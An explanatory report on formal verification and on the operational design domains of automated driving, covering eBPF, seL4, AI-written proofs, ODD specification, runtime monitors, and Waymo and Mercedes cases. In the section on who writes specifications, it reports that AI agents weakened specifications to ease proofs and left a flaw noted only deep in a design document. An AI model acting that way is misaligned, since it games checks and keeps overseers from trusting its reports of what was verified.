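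No checker can always determine whether a program ever prints the number 7. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program A finishes. We would write a program B that runs A with its output switched off and then prints 7. B prints 7 if and only if A finishes, so checking B would show whether A finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program. A similar construction works for the other properties.

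The theorem still allows people to prove a particular program correct, as the seL4 team did, or to build a checker that sometimes rejects good programs. The other option is to restrict the language. If every program must finish within a fixed number of steps and use a fixed amount of memory, a checker could in principle run each program on every possible input. That could still take centuries, so practical checkers for restricted languages over-approximate a program's behavior, and they also reject some good programs.

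### Linux's checker for small programs

Linux uses such a checker for eBPF, a feature that lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic or record what the system is doing. A bad program could crash the whole machine, so the kernel first runs each one through the eBPF verifier. According to *Keel* (2026), the verifier checks that the program uses memory safely and finishes on every input.

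The rules keep the programs small. Each gets 512 bytes of stack, the memory for its temporary values. A program may contain a loop only if the verifier can show that it ends, and before 2019 programs could not contain loops at all. The verifier follows every path through the program and rejects the program if this means processing more than a million instructions, counting an instruction again each time a new path reaches it. Where users without special privileges can load programs at all, their programs are limited to 4,096 instructions.

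Even very simple programs can fail verification. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) describes one that reads the number of the queue on which a network packet arrived, adds 1, and keeps the last binary digit. The source code is correct, but compiling it without optimisation makes the verifier lose track of which value is an address and reject the program for an invalid memory access.

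*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects had made to get safe programs past the verifier. In 27 of them, the developers broke up a large program that exceeded the verifier's limits. The developers of one caching program had to split it into seven. The study shows that the verifier's restrictions exclude useful programs, but it doesn't show how often, because it collected only programs that had been rejected.

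The verifier also accepts some programs it should reject. A 2020 flaw, CVE-2020-8835, made it miscalculate the possible results of 32-bit operations, which let an attacker read and write kernel memory outside the permitted range. Many other bugs fall outside its specification, because a program can use memory safely and finish on time but still give the wrong answer. *Heimdall* (2026), a system that uses AI to translate eBPF programs into Rust, found 137 places in 115 programs where the code didn't check the result of a call to the kernel.

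Some researchers want to reduce false rejections by having the developer's tools, rather than the kernel, search for a proof. The kernel would then only have to check it. According to *Keel*, two such projects have shown that the kernel could accept thousands of safe programs it had previously rejected. But *Keel* also reports 13 previously unknown bugs in the proposed checkers, some of which could let unsafe programs through. A restricted language makes each program easier to check, but users then depend on the checker, which is a complicated program that also needs verifying.

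### What makes a component hard to prove

How hard a component is to verify depends more on how complex its behaviour is and whether it has a precise specification than on how many uses it has. A kernel that serves thousands of purposes has a proof, yet the proof of an eBPF program can fail even when the program has one narrow purpose and a few lines of code.

The seL4 project shows how complexity adds to the work of verification. About 80% of the properties that Klein and colleagues proved concerned invariants, which are conditions that no kernel operation may break, such as every link in a list pointing to the right place. If another activity can start halfway through an operation, the invariants that activity relies on must hold at that point too. The designers therefore avoided multiple cores and most interrupts, neither of which depends on how many uses the kernel has.

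Engineers could also write a specification, because they can describe exactly what a request to a kernel should do. The abstract specification took about four person-months to write and is a third the size of the C code. Nobody has an equally exact description of which images show a dry motorway, or of what counts as a good answer from a general-purpose AI model.

Breadth makes a proof harder when it adds behaviour. If the designers of seL4 had put file systems, network protocols and hundreds of device drivers inside the kernel, the proof would have been far larger, though the kernel would have served roughly the same purposes as it does with those parts running on top. Leaving them out weakens the guarantee for each use. A customer who needs a correct file system, for example, is assured only that a faulty one cannot damage the rest of the system.

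seL4 and CompCert are favourable examples, since experts designed both with proof in mind and spent years on them. Most software had no such start, and until recently few organisations could have afforded to verify it afterwards.

### Proofs written by AI

In 2025 and 2026, AI models became good enough at writing proofs to change this calculation. Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE-Bench*, took 849 proof tasks from eight verified systems written in Rust, including an operating system and a memory allocator. Each model received the code and its specification and had to write a proof that an automatic verifier would accept. These are the results for models working through a general coding agent:

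| Model | Tasks proved | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 3.3 | $0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 3.7 | $1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 9.2 | $6.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 7.2 | $5.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 15.3 | $13.70 |

Opus 4.5 proved 93% of the tasks from one of the eight systems that was not public when the companies trained these models, so memorised proofs do not explain the best results. In 460 tasks, however, the benchmark gave the models the statements of lemmas, the smaller results into which human experts had divided the proof. Without them, Opus 4.5's success rate on those tasks fell from 92% to 87%. On the hardest project, which manages clusters of computers, it proved only 41% without the lemmas, at $96 per task.

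Other results depend heavily on the model and the project. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used seL4's existing proofs to train a model small enough to run locally. It proved 51.67% of 660 theorems held back from training. The best earlier result on seL4 was 27.06%, but on a different set of 340 theorems. *KVerus* (2026) reports a 51.0% success rate on tasks inside complete Rust projects, and its system also verified 23 functions that had no previous proof.

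The most ambitious project so far is a proof of xv6, a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) directed AI agents that wrote nearly all of the proof, which they describe in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and was not designed for verification. It runs on eight cores with interrupts enabled, so the proof had to deal with much of the complexity that seL4's designers had avoided. The proof also covers the machine code, so there is no need to trust the compiler.

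The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers. Even if both researchers had done nothing else, they would have spent about seven person-months, compared with 11 person-years for seL4. The two proofs establish different things, though, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on tools that did not exist in 2009. They are also experts who gave the agents more than 6,000 instructions. They found the agents effective at completing proofs but poor at choosing abstractions and reasoning about concurrency, which is consistent with the results on the benchmark's hardest project.

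The proof exposed ten bugs in the kernel. One came from an unrecorded limit on the kernel's domain. Developers had tested xv6 only on an emulator that starts with a memory feature switched on, but under the processor's specification the feature starts switched off. On hardware that followed the specification, the kernel would not have handled the resulting signals from the processor.

In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) makes the even larger claim that in five weeks he directed AI agents through a chain of proofs from application code to a processor design. This is one researcher's account of his own project, so it is weaker evidence than the benchmark.

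Reducing the work needed for a proof matters most where engineers restrict a component only to make the proof practical. seL4 was originally restricted to one core partly for this reason, and the xv6 proof suggests that such restrictions will become harder to justify.

### Who writes the specification?

A proof checker can reject an invalid proof, but it cannot check whether the theorem is the one people need. In the xv6 project, agents sometimes changed a function's specification to make its proof easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then put specifications and proofs in separate files to make clear which files the agents should leave alone. They also required all the intermediate results to support a single theorem about the whole system, so the final proof would fail if a specification was too weak to support it.

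These precautions did not catch everything. At one stage, the project had a theorem that files would survive a crash. The theorem was valid but useless, because it assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

*Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) found a similar problem in AI-assisted proofs of Rust programs. A proof can contain "assume" statements, which make the verifier accept a condition without proof. These can hide a weakened specification while the tool still reports the program as verified.

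Writing a specification can reveal a mistake. In xv6, a program can ask the kernel to end another program by giving its number. If the program gave the number 0, the kernel marked an unused slot, and some later program would be killed as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's internal rules, so a proof that the kernel followed them would have succeeded. The researchers noticed the mistake because an accurate specification would have had to include this behaviour, which they decided nobody could want.

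The final xv6 theorem also has limits that are easy to miss. It states which outputs may appear when a user types certain commands, but it does not require any output, so a system that printed nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 to confirm that it does respond. The theorem's statement depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, in addition to the standard model of the processor. The proof checker checks most of the other 1.6 million lines, but a person still has to read those definitions and judge whether they describe the right behaviour.

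## How is a domain written down, and what happens when the system leaves it?

Suppose a carmaker builds a driving system for use on motorways, in daylight, without heavy rain, at up to 100 km/h. A computer can't check these conditions until someone has turned words like "heavy rain" into measurable limits. The car then needs a way to tell that it is approaching a limit, and something safe to do when it gets there.

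### From a sentence to a list of limits

ISO 34503, the international standard for specifying ODDs, sorts operating conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery covers fixed features such as road type and junctions. Environmental conditions include weather and light. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle's own speed. In the carmaker's sentence, "motorway" is scenery, daylight and rain are environmental conditions, and the speed limit falls under dynamic elements.

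The categories also work as a checklist. An engineer who goes through them will find that the sentence leaves open whether the system works in fog, in tunnels, through roadworks, or near people standing beside a broken-down car.

Words such as "heavy" have to be defined with numbers. The carmaker could use 7.6 mm an hour, the rate above which meteorologists often call rain heavy. For daylight, it could set a minimum light level. Rabe gives 500 lux as an example in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*. That is about the level in a well-lit office or outdoors around sunrise, so the system could start operating then.

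ASAM designed its OpenODD language to express such limits in a form that machines can process and people can read. Whoever writes a description starts from an existing list of attributes, such as BSI's, and must classify every value of each attribute as inside or outside the domain. A default rule classifies anything the writer skips. The alternative to Shakeri's permissive assumption is a restrictive default, which excludes every omitted condition. This is safer, but the writer must then list many harmless conditions before the system may run at all.

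### Checking the description with a solver

Engineers commonly write these descriptions in YAML, a plain-text format of names and indented values. Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, present a tool that translates YAML into formulas for a solver called Z3. The solver looks for values that make all the formulas true at once. It answers "sat" (satisfiable) if such values exist and "unsat" if none do. In the style of VeriODD's examples, the carmaker's domain might look like this:

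```
suitable:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    road_type: motorway
    light: >= 500 lx
    speed: <= 100 km/h
unsuitable:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    rainfall: > 7.6 mm/h
domain:
  INCLUDE_AND: suitable
  EXCLUDE_OR: unsuitable
```

As a formula, the domain is

(road type = motorway) and (light ≥ 500) and (speed ≤ 100) and not (rainfall > 7.6)

VeriODD's consistency check passes only this formula to the solver. The solver returns sat, because a dry motorway at 10,000 lux and 80 km/h satisfies every part. If someone adds a minimum speed of 110 km/h, the solver returns unsat, because no speed is both at most 100 km/h and at least 110 km/h. The domain is then empty. The check finds only complete contradictions. If someone enters a minimum of 50,000 lux instead of 500, the solver still returns sat, although the system would be allowed to operate only in bright sunshine.

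The conformance check adds the current conditions to the formula and tests whether it is satisfiable. On a motorway at 20,000 lux and 90 km/h, with 2 mm of rain an hour, it is satisfiable, so the car is inside its domain. If the rain increases to 12 mm an hour, the formula becomes unsatisfiable and the car is outside its domain.

Rafie and colleagues demonstrate this with a parking assistant. Its suitable conditions are a parking area longer than 12 m and a curve. It must not operate where the surface has puddles or snow and the area is also on the hard shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. They describe a snow-covered area 13 m long, on a curve and on the shoulder. The solver returns sat for the suitable conditions alone and unsat for the whole domain, so an engineer can see that the exclusion caused the rejection.

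A sat result can mislead if a reading is missing. When the rain sensor fails and the car reports no rainfall value, the solver can assign any value, including 0, and will return sat. A more cautious check tests whether the present conditions are compatible with being *outside* the domain, and treats the car as inside only if the result is unsat. Units can also cause errors. The parking description gives the length as 12 m, but the resulting formula contains only the number 12, so a reading in feet could pass when it should fail.

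Rafie and colleagues compared the tool's translations with the expected output in 145 tests. They also checked up to 5,000 sets of current conditions against one small domain and one with 1,000 variables, and the checking time grew roughly in proportion to the number of sets. The checks are therefore fast enough to run often, but they don't test whether the readings are correct.

### What the car measures instead

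The description is about the world, whereas the driving system receives numbers from sensors. For every condition in the example, the two can disagree:

| Condition | Limit in the description | What the car might use | How they can disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Motorway | Satellite position and a map | The position falls on a parallel road, or the map is old |
| Daylight | At least 500 lux | Camera brightness | Automatic exposure makes a dim scene look bright |
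| Rain | At most 7.6 mm an hour | Drops on the windscreen | Spray from a lorry looks like rain |
| Speed | At most 100 km/h | Rotation of the wheels | A wheel locks while the car slides |

A proof that the lane-detection network is correct applies to a particular set of camera images. It covers the domain description only if that set includes every image the camera could produce in the situations the description allows. Nobody can check this without a formula for those images. Most proofs about images cover only small changes to particular pictures, so the next image from a real drive will almost certainly fall outside the proven set.

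A proof about speeds and distances, like those of Nenchev and colleagues, applies only while the sensors measure these values correctly. The carmaker chose daylight and light rain because it expects the sensors to work in those conditions, but the proof does not establish that they do.

Sensor data do not always show whether a car is inside its domain. A thin sheet of ice can look just like a wet road in an image. If the domain includes wet roads and excludes ice, no software can tell from that image alone whether the car is inside.

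In a 2026 doctoral proposal, Rabe suggests connecting descriptions and images through the data that engineers use to train and test a network. Engineers would first define scenarios, each combining the vehicle's motion, the other road users and the surroundings, and then assign every recorded image to the scenarios it shows. They could then check whether each scenario has any images, whether it has enough, and whether the collection is balanced. For example, a carmaker that found 40,000 images of dry motorways and 12 of moderate rain would know to record more driving in moderate rain. Rabe planned to test the method on standard driving datasets but had not yet done so.

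Even a well-covered scenario gives weaker evidence than a proof, because thousands of images of moderate rain don't include every possible one. Rabe would also remove scenarios that make no sense, such as a car crossing a motorway. This keeps the list manageable, but it can exclude situations that do occur, such as a car spinning across a motorway after a crash.

### Conditions nobody listed

ASAM accepts that no practical description will cover everything that can occur, and cites BSI's comment that a list of attributes can never be exhaustive. At most, a description can cover every attribute on the list it started from.

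Just after a downpour, a car could be driving at 90 km/h on a motorway in sunshine. Rainfall is 0 and the other conditions are also within the written domain, so the solver returns sat. But the road is still covered in water, lorries are throwing up spray, and the camera can barely detect the lane markings. The carmaker excluded heavy rain because it hides the markings and reduces grip, but it didn't exclude water on the road or spray, which cause the same problems.

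Unlisted conditions are the hardest to deal with because engineers use the same list throughout development to decide which images to collect, which preconditions to write, which situations to simulate and which readings to monitor. If rainfall is listed with the wrong limit, a simulation or a road test may expose the mistake. If spray is not listed, it is probably also missing from the training data, the simulator and the monitor, so comparing them will not reveal the omission. The take-off model of Kaakai and colleagues had the same fault, because its designers left air temperature out of the domain.

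### Watching for effects

The simplest domain monitor compares readings with limits, as the conformance check does. It can detect heavy rain but not spray. Other monitors try to detect that a component is working badly, whatever the cause. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components* that this is particularly difficult when the correct answer is unavailable during operation. For example, a car that relies on a network to find lane markings does not have the correct positions to compare with the network's output.

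A detailed map can partly replace the correct answer when a monitor checks what a vehicle perceives. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) describes a monitor that compares the lane markings and landmarks the vehicle perceives with those on its map. Spray would cause a mismatch even if nobody had anticipated it, but so would repainted markings, even though the car might be driving well.

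To interpret such evidence, Sun uses a Bayesian network, a model that combines observations with probabilities estimated beforehand, here from testing. Suppose tests showed that lane detection fails on 1% of dry stretches and 20% of wet ones, and that a mismatch with the map accompanies 90% of failures and 5% of correct detections. When a mismatch occurs, the probability that lane detection has failed is then about 15% on a dry road and about 82% on a wet one. The monitor could reasonably ignore a single mismatch on a dry road but respond to one on a wet road. Sun tested the monitor in a simulator and on data from real driving.

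### Learning a monitor from simulation

In 2022 Hazem Torfah and colleagues proposed a way to learn a monitor from simulated drives, using only quantities that a real vehicle could observe. Cluitmans restates the method and tests a version of it in a 2025 bachelor's thesis, *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*.

The method places a sequence of observations inside the domain if every drive that could have produced it stays safe for a further d time steps. If a wet road and an icy road produce the same observations, and the car would skid on the ice within d steps, those observations are outside the domain even when the road is only wet. The definition therefore excludes some situations in which the car would have stayed safe, because the sensors cannot distinguish them from unsafe ones.

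Nobody knows this domain in advance, so the method approximates it:

1. Engineers choose what the monitor may observe. A simulator knows the exact position of every car, for example, but a real car does not, so they leave that out.
2. They describe a family of traffic situations in Scenic, a programming language that generates random scenes, and simulate many drives.
3. They label each short stretch of observations according to whether the car broke its safety rule d steps later.
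4. They train a classifier on the labelled stretches. A common choice is a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the distance below 20 m?"
5. They run the monitor in new simulations, add the cases it got wrong to the training data, and train it again.

Because the labels come from the system's behaviour, the monitor can learn limits that the designers never wrote down. If low sun blinds the camera at 5,000 lux, simulated crashes will reveal that limit, provided the simulator reproduces glare.

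Cluitmans tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid a parked one, in three scenarios of increasing complexity. When the monitor raised an alarm, the car braked. In the simplest scenario, the car had very few collisions and the proportion of drives with an alarm stayed stable. In the more complex ones, the decision trees fitted their training data too closely, so they raised alarms far more often than collisions occurred. Cluitmans concluded that complex traffic needs a different kind of classifier. Cluitmans left out VerifAI, a tool that the full method uses to generate data, so these results do not show how well the full method would have done.

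In *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2025) predict the system's future states from its past states instead of learning to classify observations directly. Their method requires no knowledge of how the system or its controller works internally.

The guarantee for a learned monitor is statistical. Suppose engineers have finished training a monitor and want to know its error rate to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, they need

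n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

new random simulations. For an accuracy of one percentage point and 99.9% confidence, that is about 38,000. The result is an average over the situations that the simulator generates, so a monitor with a 1% error rate might fail every time on one rare combination of conditions. It also does not apply to conditions that the simulator leaves out. Torfah and colleagues later had several trees vote on each decision, which helps when they make different mistakes but not when they have all learned from simulations without spray.

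### False alarms and missed exits

A monitor can miss an exit from the domain or raise a false alarm, and reducing one error usually increases the other. A monitor that always raises an alarm never misses an exit, but the car never drives. Cluitmans follows Torfah and colleagues in preferring false alarms, since a missed exit can kill someone and a false alarm usually only interrupts a trip.

False alarms can outnumber real ones, because exits from the domain are rare. Suppose one minute of driving in 10,000 contains a real exit, and a monitor detects 99% of exits but raises an alarm in 1% of ordinary minutes. In 10,000 minutes, or about a week of continuous driving, it will raise roughly 100 false alarms and one real one. If the car stops each time, it will stop needlessly about every 100 minutes. On a motorway those stops are dangerous, because another vehicle may hit the stationary car.

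An alarm can also be correct but come too late to prevent a collision. Cluitmans counted an alarm as late if the car braked but still hit the parked car. The prediction period d must be at least as long as the response takes, and a car travelling at 100 km/h takes about seven seconds to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². Predicting seven seconds ahead is harder than predicting one second ahead, so a system that needs a long time to respond will tend to have more false alarms.

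### Proof inside the domain, tests outside

A system can sometimes keep operating outside the domain where a proof holds. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, prove what they can inside a domain, test the rest, and combine the two results into one probability.

Their main example is an automatic emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the vehicle in front is wide enough, and the laser's accuracy if there is no rain or snow in the air. The third sensor, a camera with a learned model, has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings.

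If two of the three readings are within 1 m of the true distance, so is the median. Say the vehicle in front is 40 m away, the radar reads 40.6 m and the laser reads 39.5 m. If the camera reads 12 m, the median is 39.5 m, and if it reads 90 m, the median is 40.6 m. The camera can therefore fail completely without putting the median off by more than 1 m. Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, so the distance needs no testing inside the domain of wide vehicles and clear air.

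That domain contained 35% of the situations in their simulations, so they could spend all their testing time on the other 65%. After eight hours they could state with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the whole range of conditions for eight hours gave a lower bound of only 91.55%, which the combined method had exceeded after 15 minutes. In a second example, a drone flew along a wall in wind, and the domain for the proof contained 53% of the situations. The combined method raised the lower bound from 99.61% to 99.81%.

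These are better results for the same effort, but a guarantee of 94.59% still allows the car to get too close in about one case in 18. Vin and colleagues deliberately simplified both examples. They assumed that the manufacturers' guarantees hold and that full braking has a 99% chance of slowing the car as expected. They simulated each distance sensor by adding errors to the true distance, so the analysis never deals with a camera image. The problem of relating rain to its effect on pixels therefore remains within the sensor guarantees. They left the difference between simulator and road to future work.

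A carmaker could use the same approach to claim a proof for clear air and a tested success rate for rain. It would then have to decide whether that rate is high enough to include rain in the domain it sells.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

In the braking example, Vin and colleagues put a small filter after the controller that normally sets the throttle. The filter orders full braking whenever the measured distance falls below a danger threshold, and they prove that it does so. They prove nothing about the throttle controller, which can contain almost any mistake without preventing the order to brake.

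The filter resembles the Simplex design, which engineers developed in the 1990s to make it safe to upgrade control software on a running system. A Simplex system has a complex controller for normal operation, a simple controller as a backup, and a rule for switching between them. Engineers have to verify only the simple controller and the switching rule. If the complex controller is a neural network, they can retrain it every week without repeating the proof, as long as the simple controller can take over in time.

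The simple controller can keep the system safe only if it takes over in certain states, which form its recoverable region. The system must switch to the simple controller before reaching the edge of this region, because the complex controller stays in charge until the next check and may do the wrong thing.

Suppose the carmaker's car approaches a tunnel, where the light falls below 500 lux. The fallback brakes at 4 m/s² and has to stop the car before the entrance. From 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), it needs 27.8²/8, or about 96 m, to stop. The switching rule runs once a second, and between checks the complex controller might accelerate the car at up to 2 m/s².

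The rule has to switch to the fallback about 140 m from the tunnel, even though the fallback itself needs only 96 m to stop the car, because the complex controller could speed up before the next check. Suppose the car is 130 m from the tunnel at one check. If the fallback takes over then, it will stop the car with more than 30 m to spare. If the rule waits for the next check, the complex controller could speed up to 29.8 m/s and cover 28.8 m in the following second. The car would then be 101 m from the tunnel and need 111 m to stop.

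In general, the system must switch away from the complex controller whenever any action by that controller could take the system out of the recoverable region before the next check. Teuber and colleagues used the same reasoning to decide which actions a network may choose. Measurement errors increase the required margin, and Vin and colleagues set their braking threshold at the minimum safe distance plus the largest error the distance estimate may contain.

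A monitor that waits for the light sensor to read less than 500 lux would switch inside the tunnel, which is too late. The car can avoid this because its map shows the tunnel. It can't use the map to anticipate a sudden downpour, so it may already be in heavy rain when the monitor responds.

### The monitor and fallback have domains too

A sceptic could object that the carmaker now has three components that work only under certain conditions, where before it had one. The monitor depends on its sensors, and the fallback depends on the brakes, the grip of the tyres and somewhere to stop. If each needs its own monitor and fallback, then those will need their own too, and so on without end.

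The objection is serious because the fallback takes over when the car leaves the main system's domain, so it has to work in the downpour. If the wet road allows a deceleration of only 3 m/s², the car needs 129 m to stop from 100 km/h instead of 96 m, and a proof that assumes a dry road does not apply. The fallback's domain must include every state in which the monitor might hand over control, including those reached because of a late alarm.

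Engineers can often meet this requirement because the fallback has less to do. It does not need to overtake, merge or follow a route, so a short program may be enough, and engineers may be able to prove it safe over a wider range of conditions than the main system. The proof is much more complicated for an aeroplane, which has to keep flying and land, than for a car, which can usually stop.

A fallback also helps little if the same event disables both it and the main controller, as happened with Ariane 5's two identical inertial units. In the carmaker's system, spray could hide the lane markings from the main controller and from a fallback that uses the same camera to find the hard shoulder. Radar is much less sensitive to spray, so a radar-based fallback could still brake behind a lorry. But it could not detect the lane markings either, so it might have to stop in a live lane.

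## What does a restricted domain cost in use?

The drawbacks of a restricted domain are easiest to see in automated driving, because companies announce where their cars will drive and regulators publish reports when something goes wrong. A car with a restricted domain cannot serve some trips at all. On others, it has to hand control to a person, or the company suspends service because of a storm or roadworks. To expand the domain later, the company has to repeat part of its safety work.

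The makers of these vehicles rely mostly on testing and operating data, not formal proof. California, for example, requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy a light vehicle (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). For these companies, a smaller domain mainly means fewer situations to test.

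### Motorway driving under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets the requirements for automated lane-keeping systems. In these SAE level 3 systems, the car drives itself within its ODD, and the person in the driver's seat may look away but must take over when prompted. According to the United Nations treaty record, the regulation took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties.

The first version allowed a car to drive itself in a single lane at up to 60 km/h, and only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Traffic on such roads usually moves faster than that, so *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes the system as primarily a traffic jam assistant.

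Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h in September 2020, before the regulation had taken effect. The session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* shows that most of the countries that spoke were supportive, but Switzerland opposed the proposed speed. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the higher limit in June 2022, and it entered into force on 4 January 2023. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the same amendment added rules for changing lanes, responding to emergency vehicles, and bringing the car to a safe stop.

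A higher speed limit demands more of the system, partly because the car needs more distance to stop. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 35 m to stop from 60 km/h and 163 m from 130 km/h. If a driver needs ten seconds to look up from a film and take control, the car covers 167 m at 60 km/h and 361 m at 130 km/h, so at the higher speed it has to recognise the end of its domain from much farther away. A car that changes lanes must also account for vehicles approaching from behind, which matter less to a car that stays in its lane.

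### A level 3 car that few people could use

Mercedes-Benz sold a level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany under this regulation and in parts of the United States under state rules. It debuted in America in late 2023, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. Mercedes told Carscoops that the system worked at up to 95 km/h in Germany but only 60 km/h in the United States.

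Besides the speed condition, Particle News, a news aggregator, lists mapped highways, daylight, clear weather, readable lane lines and often a vehicle in front to follow. An American owner could watch a film in a highway traffic jam on a sunny morning, but had to take over when the jam cleared or it began to rain. Roadworks could also make the system unavailable. In June 2025, MBUSA (2025), the company's American arm, announced a software update that made Drive Pilot available in more situations, including certain construction zones.

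The domain excluded much of the driving that owners might have wanted the system to do, just as the safe speed band for ACAS Xu excluded take-off and landing. American buyers paid about $2,500 a year for the system.

In January 2026, electrive reported that Mercedes had paused its Level 3 system (*Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance*, 2026). WardsAuto reported that the updated S-Class would instead have a driver-assistance system in the American market while Mercedes worked on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). Particle News attributes the pause to middling demand and high costs, and also mentions the narrow domain and limited legal availability. It is hard to tell how much the narrow domain mattered, since a cheaper system with the same limits might have sold better.

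The replacement also works in cities, and Mercedes offers it on another model, the CLA, at $3,950 for three years. However, the driver must now watch the road throughout. According to RDW, the driver is ultimately responsible when using an assistance system, whereas the manufacturer is responsible for fully automated driving. In Hoare's notation, Mercedes widened the precondition P to cover more places and weakened the guarantee Q, which no longer covers driving while the driver looks away.

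### Waymo's domain

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, operates at level 4, without a driver in the car. By November 2026 it served 15 American cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

Waymo's declared domain is wider than its city-by-city expansion might suggest, and its main restriction is geographic. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), the ODD that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved includes all road types that a taxi can use, all speed limits, all hours of the day, and "all rain, fog, and other conditions" except widespread snow or ice on the road.

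Enlarging the map takes time. The DMV approved new areas of California on 21 November 2025, including San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo also needed approval for its passenger safety plan, which it requested on 28 January 2026. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved the plan on 14 August, 266 days after the DMV's decision. For the previous ODD update, the two approvals were only 45 days apart. The 2026 request also covered a new type of vehicle and Waymo had to supplement it, so engineering work alone doesn't account for the longer wait.

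Waymo itself also validates its technology in each new area before removing the driver, even though it describes the technology as "highly transferable to new environments". Paoletto reports that this process includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads.

### Floods

Waymo can also restrict its cars temporarily within the approved domain, for instance at certain times or in certain weather. It did this after an accident in San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes an empty car that came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. The car detected water it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but kept going. The water swept it into a creek, according to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026).

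Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, on the day of the accident, it excluded times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads from the vehicles' domain. A company can shrink a domain this quickly because, by Hoare's rule, its existing safety claim carries over to the smaller domain, but the claim doesn't automatically carry over to a larger one.

Keeping cars inside the smaller domain was harder, because Waymo had to predict where floods would occur. A month later, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, some of its cars encountered floodwater in Atlanta and one had to be recovered. Waymo paused service there. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo also paused service in San Francisco during a storm in November, after several cars got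 stuck at flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

A more cautious response to water can also make a car stop unnecessarily. SFist reports that earlier versions of the software sometimes stopped in traffic because of small puddles, and suggests that the version in the San Antonio car overcompensated for this.

### Freeway roadworks

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, which added freeway construction zones to its domain. A year later, those zones caused its most serious restriction.

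NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first incidents. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes prioritised avoiding another hazard.

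Waymo stopped freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began returning to freeways on 25 June with new software. After the recall, Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that such episodes called into question how the company validated its quick fixes. Later events supported the criticism. On 5 November three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

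The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets. It has since filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the intersection recall followed a collision involving an officer directing traffic.

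Waymo says its cars pass through more than 10,000 construction zones a day. At that rate they would have met about 380,000 between 11 April and 18 May, so the 13 incidents amount to roughly one per 29,000 encounters. The total includes city streets, so this is not a failure rate for freeways. The failures also cluster, which the average does not show. If each encounter failed independently at that rate, the chance of seven or more failures on a given day would be less than one in ten million. The cars run similar software and can meet the same roadworks within hours of each other, so a mistake by one is likely to recur in others.

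None of these conditions was clearly outside the ODD the DMV had approved. The written domain included freeways and all rain, and its exclusions did not mention roadworks or floods. Waymo discovered some of its cars' real limits in service and then restricted where they could go.

### Lost trips and remote help

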